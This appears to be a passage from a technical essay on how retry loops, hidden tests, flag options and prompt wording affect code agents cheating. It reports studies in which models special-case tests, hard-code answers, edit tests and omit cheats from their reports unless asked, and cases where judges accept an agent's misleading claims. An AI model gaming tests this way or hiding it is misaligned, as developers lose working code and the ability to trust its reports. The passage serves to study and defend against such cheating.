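Suppose η is one percentage point and the stored best is 62%. Submissions that score 58.3% and 62.9% both get the answer 62%, so the entrant can't tell which was better. A submission that scores 63.7% gets the answer 64%, and a later submission must then score above 65% to change the answer.

The majority-vote attack requires the attacker to identify which of many random lists did slightly better than chance. The Ladder prevents this by returning the same number for almost all of them.

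The proof counts possible histories, as in the bounds on adaptive queries. A score between 0 and 1 can rise by at least η only about 1/η times. The whole history is therefore determined by when the rises occurred and what the new scores were, however many submissions came between them. With a suitable η, after k submissions scored on n examples, the released score is very likely to differ from the true score of the best submission by at most an amount of order

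(log(kn)/n)^(1/3).

With ordinary scores, the error under attack can grow like √(k/n). Under the Ladder, the error bound depends on k only through a logarithm, so a thousand more submissions add little to it. The guarantee covers only the best score so far, not the scores of the other attempts.

The guarantee is also loose at practical sizes. For 1,000 submissions and 4,000 examples, the inequality behind it gives a margin of more than 20 percentage points, even with the best choice of η. The Ladder did much better in tests. Blum and Hardt attacked a version that sets its own step size from the noise in each comparison, and the inflation was no larger than chance would produce among that many random lists. When they applied this version to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition, the rankings barely changed, so honest entrants lost little, at least in that competition.

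Bertran and colleagues reduced the checker's answer to a single bit, and their research agents performed as well as they did with full scores. On the five classification datasets, the theory guaranteed with 95% confidence that the validation scores were accurate to within 0.6 to 2.5 percentage points. The actual gaps were at most 1.9 points.

Both versions are weaker if the generator gets several sets of answers. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that when an entrant has M accounts, each with its own Ladder, the number of examples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to M. Ten agents that work in parallel and share their results could therefore require ten times as many examples as one agent.

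Separate rankings cause a similar problem. If a loop tracks separate records for accuracy, speed and memory use, a submission can set a record in one while falling behind in the others. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) points out that many more submissions can then set a record, and each new record releases information.

### Fewer retries, or a fresh start

Limiting retries loses few completed tasks if late attempts rarely succeed. Kiecker and colleagues measured this for six set-ups that write code, write tests or translate code between languages. They ran each set-up with three low-cost models and allowed up to ten repairs. For four of the set-ups, the table shows the percentage by which each repair increased the number of completed tasks.

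| Set-up | Repair 1 | Repair 2 | Repair 3 | Repair 4 | Repair 5 | Repair 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test writing, plain chat | 266.7% | 92.2% | 11.5% | 12.7% | 5.9% | 0.0% |
| Test writing, CASCADE | 14.3% | 3.1% | 3.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Code writing, INTERVENOR | 6.7% | 1.7% | 1.2% | 1.9% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Code translation, LDB | 31.7% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

The first three or four repairs brought most of the gain, and the gain from further repairs was close to zero soon after the fifth to seventh. Arimbur also found that the first repair helped most for every model tested, and recommends allowing at least one repair.

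These figures show how many completed tasks are lost under a limit, but not how many exploits it prevents. Automatic checks decided what counted as complete, so some late completions may be false passes. If many are, a limit loses even fewer genuine completions than the table suggests. The curves also don't show that the feedback had run out of useful information, because independent resampling slows down in the same way once the easy tasks have passed.

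The benefit of limiting retries depends on when exploits appear. In Ghosh's experiment, even a ban on retries wouldn't have stopped the 16 cheats that came before any failure. In score-guided loops, the first exploit often came after several rounds, so a limit is more likely to end the run before one appears.

Restarting from the original prompt lets the loop continue without the accumulated messages. Each new attempt then has the same false-pass rate as a first attempt, and more restarts will not lower that rate. Restarting also achieves little if the generator can read the same tests again.

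One compromise allows a single informed repair after each fresh attempt. Suppose a fresh attempt has g = 0.05 and b = 0.001, and an informed repair has g = 0.10 and b = 0.01. Two fresh attempts give a genuine pass 9.7% of the time, with a false-pass share of 2%. A fresh attempt followed by a repair gives a genuine pass 14.5% of the time, with a false-pass share of 6.8%. Repeating the pair from a clean start keeps that share at 6.8%, whereas continuing with informed repairs would raise it towards 9%. I know of no experiment that has measured these rates on a strong model, so a designer would need to estimate them from a sample of tasks.

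### A way to stop without passing

In ImpossibleBench's default set-up, the instructions for the software tasks already told agents to stop and explain any faulty test. But the loop ran for a fixed number of turns and kept reporting failures, so an agent that followed the instructions had no way to finish.

Zhong and colleagues then told the agents to submit the text `flag_for_human_intervention` if they found an error in the task. Submitting this text ended the run at once. On the conflicting software tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. The change had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Success on the original tasks dropped relatively little.

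The constant-rate model explains both the benefit and the cost. Let f be the chance that an attempt ends in a flag. On an impossible task with unlimited attempts, the chance of a false pass is

b / (b + f).

Without the option, f is zero and a false pass is eventually certain. If b = 0.05 and f = 0.20, the chance of a false pass is 20%.

On a solvable task, a flag is a mistake. If f = 0.02 and false passes are negligible, a generator with g = 0.5 still solves the task 96% of the time. With g = 0.05 the rate falls to 71%, because the generator needs many attempts and each one could end in a flag. Allowing flags therefore lowers the solve rate most on hard tasks, where a generator may flag the tests as faulty when the fault is in its own attempts. Someone also has to read the flags for them to be more useful than ordinary failures.

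### Tests that the generator never sees

A developer who writes extra tests can show them to the generator or hold them back. *SpecBench* expanded the visible suite with tests that combine several features and left the held-out suite unchanged. The gap between visible and held-out scores fell from 35 percentage points to 9 on the database task, probably because the agent now had a reason to make the features work together. The gap grew by 25 points on the C compiler task and hardly changed on several others.

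The earlier example of a function that computes a product code's check digit shows what a held-out check adds. The checker has ten visible tests, and the loop has produced a program that passes them all by looking up the ten tested codes in a stored table. It returns 0 for any other code. The developer then runs the program once on 20 codes that never appeared in the loop. A correct program would pass all 20 tests, but this one is right only when the true digit is 0, which is about one code in ten. It therefore passes about two of the tests, and its chance of passing all 20 is about 10⁻²⁰.

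Three or four held-out tests would be enough to catch a table like this, but narrower faults need many more. A program that is wrong on 1% of codes has an 82% chance of passing 20 random tests, and a 95% chance of catching it requires 299. If the developer knows where programs tend to fail, a few well-chosen tests can do better than hundreds of random ones.

The main drawback of a held-out check is the work of writing tests that reject wrong programs without adding requirements. A held-out test that checks for something the description never mentioned rejects correct programs, and the generator is never given the requirement. *SpecBench* avoids this by testing only combinations of features that its specifications call for. In its results, the largest gaps grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size, so a held-out check is most useful on large projects, where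 people are least likely to read all the code.

There is also evidence that held-out tests add little. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems in which they could easily hard-code answers or edit the tests. A language-model judge was very good at spotting clear cases of cheating, and held-out tests improved detection only slightly. Ghosh's judge likewise caught all 55 cheats, and flagged 5 of 202 honest passes. On ImpossibleBench's software tasks, however, judges caught only 42% to 65% of cheats. In one case, the judge accepted an agent's claim that its change preserved compatibility with older code.

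Detecting cheating is also a narrower task than detecting wrong programs. Most of the failures in SpecBench came from features that worked separately but not together, and a judge looking for exploits could reasonably pass such a program. Held-out tests would reject it, but they can miss a special case written for an input unlike any they cover, which a judge can find.

Asking the agent is another easy check. After each run, Ghosh asked the model for a final report on what it had changed and why. In all 55 cheats, the model named the special case in its report. Without being asked, Sonnet and Opus had mentioned none of their 52 cheats.

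### How a held-out check wears out

The held-out check protects only while its results are kept from the generator. Suppose the table program fails the check, and the developer sends the generator one failed code with its expected digit. The generator adds that entry to its table and submits again. If two of the 20 true digits are 0, the results are as follows:

| Held-out failures sent back | Held-out tests passed | Correct on new codes |
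|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 20 | about 10% |
| 6 | 8 of 20 | about 10% |
| 12 | 14 of 20 | about 10% |
| 18 | 20 of 20 | about 10% |

After 18 messages, the program passes all 30 tests and is no better than before.

The same message could also help an honest generator find a real fault, so sending it back isn't always a mistake. But once a test's answer has entered the prompt, the test is visible, and the developer needs a new hidden test to replace it. Gallego compares this to computerised exams, which limit how often each question appears.

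Even a bare "fail" weakens the final check if the loop keeps trying. Suppose the held-out tests miss 5% of the wrong programs that reach them. If the generator submits ten different wrong programs, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%, even if the generator learns nothing from the failures.

Accept-or-reject decisions can also reveal information when the loop continues after both answers, as it does when an agent repeatedly improves its own software. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) proposes REUSE, a method that returns only the decision and divides an allowed error rate among all possible sequences of decisions. Ten decisions can produce up to 1,024 sequences, so an even split of a 5% error rate would leave about 0.005% for each. A stricter standard for each decision requires more examples or larger improvements, so the method will reject some small but real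 gains.

Bertran and colleagues also used their short descriptions to detect overfitting without extra held-out data. A fresh agent given a description of at most 128 tokens fell short of the original validation score on all 38 overfitted checkpoints and on 6 of the other 64. A correct program may be too large to fit into a short description.

The simplest policy is to run the held-out check once, after the retry loop has ended, and report any failure. Ghosh ran the hidden checks on a copy of the files taken after the agent's environment had shut down, so the agent could neither read the tests nor react to the result. If the developer wants to continue after a failure, a fresh attempt with a new batch of tests preserves the most of the held-out check's protection.

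### Stating the norm

These changes all affect what the loop reveals, accepts or allows. An instruction against exploits is meant to make the model less willing to use them, and it leaves the tests and messages unchanged.

Ghosh added one sentence to Claude Sonnet 5.5's instructions: "Do not special-case tests to make them pass." On the same 60 impossible tasks, the number of cheats fell from 22 to 1. On 30 solvable tasks, the model passed 28 with the sentence and 29 without it. The sentence caused no measurable loss in performance, but 30 tasks are too few to reveal a small one.

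Sentences that didn't mention special cases also reduced cheating. There were 8 cheats with a notice that an AI reviewer would read the transcript, 6 with a notice that a person would review the work, and 6 with a notice that said only that the session was recorded. The instruction with no warning of review had the largest effect, so the risk of being caught probably doesn't explain the whole reduction.

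Ghosh also tested whether a notice merely moves the cheating elsewhere. Ghosh gave Sonnet the notice about recording and a second tool that the instructions falsely described as unrecorded. Sonnet cheated on 4 of the 60 tasks, compared with 6 with the notice alone, and it wrote none of those 4 cheats through the second tool.

The successful sentence named the only kind of cheating that these models used on these tasks, which may be why it worked so well. An agent could obey it and still edit a test or copy an answer file. Ghosh tested only one wording of each sentence, on one model and one set of short programming tasks.

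Zhong and colleagues found a similar effect with longer instructions. On the conflicting single-function tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with a loose prompt and 1% of the time with a strict one, which instructed it to look for faulty tests, stop if it found one, and not shape its code to pass. The strict prompt reduced o3's rate from over 85% to 33%. It made less difference on the software tasks, lowering GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. Wording that nearly eliminates cheating on short functions may therefore do little in a large codebase.

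An instruction also can't prevent a false pass that the model doesn't recognise as one, such as when it trusts a wrong test and makes a change to satisfy it. Adding wrong feedback to the training data, as in the Cobalt experiments, addresses that error more directly.
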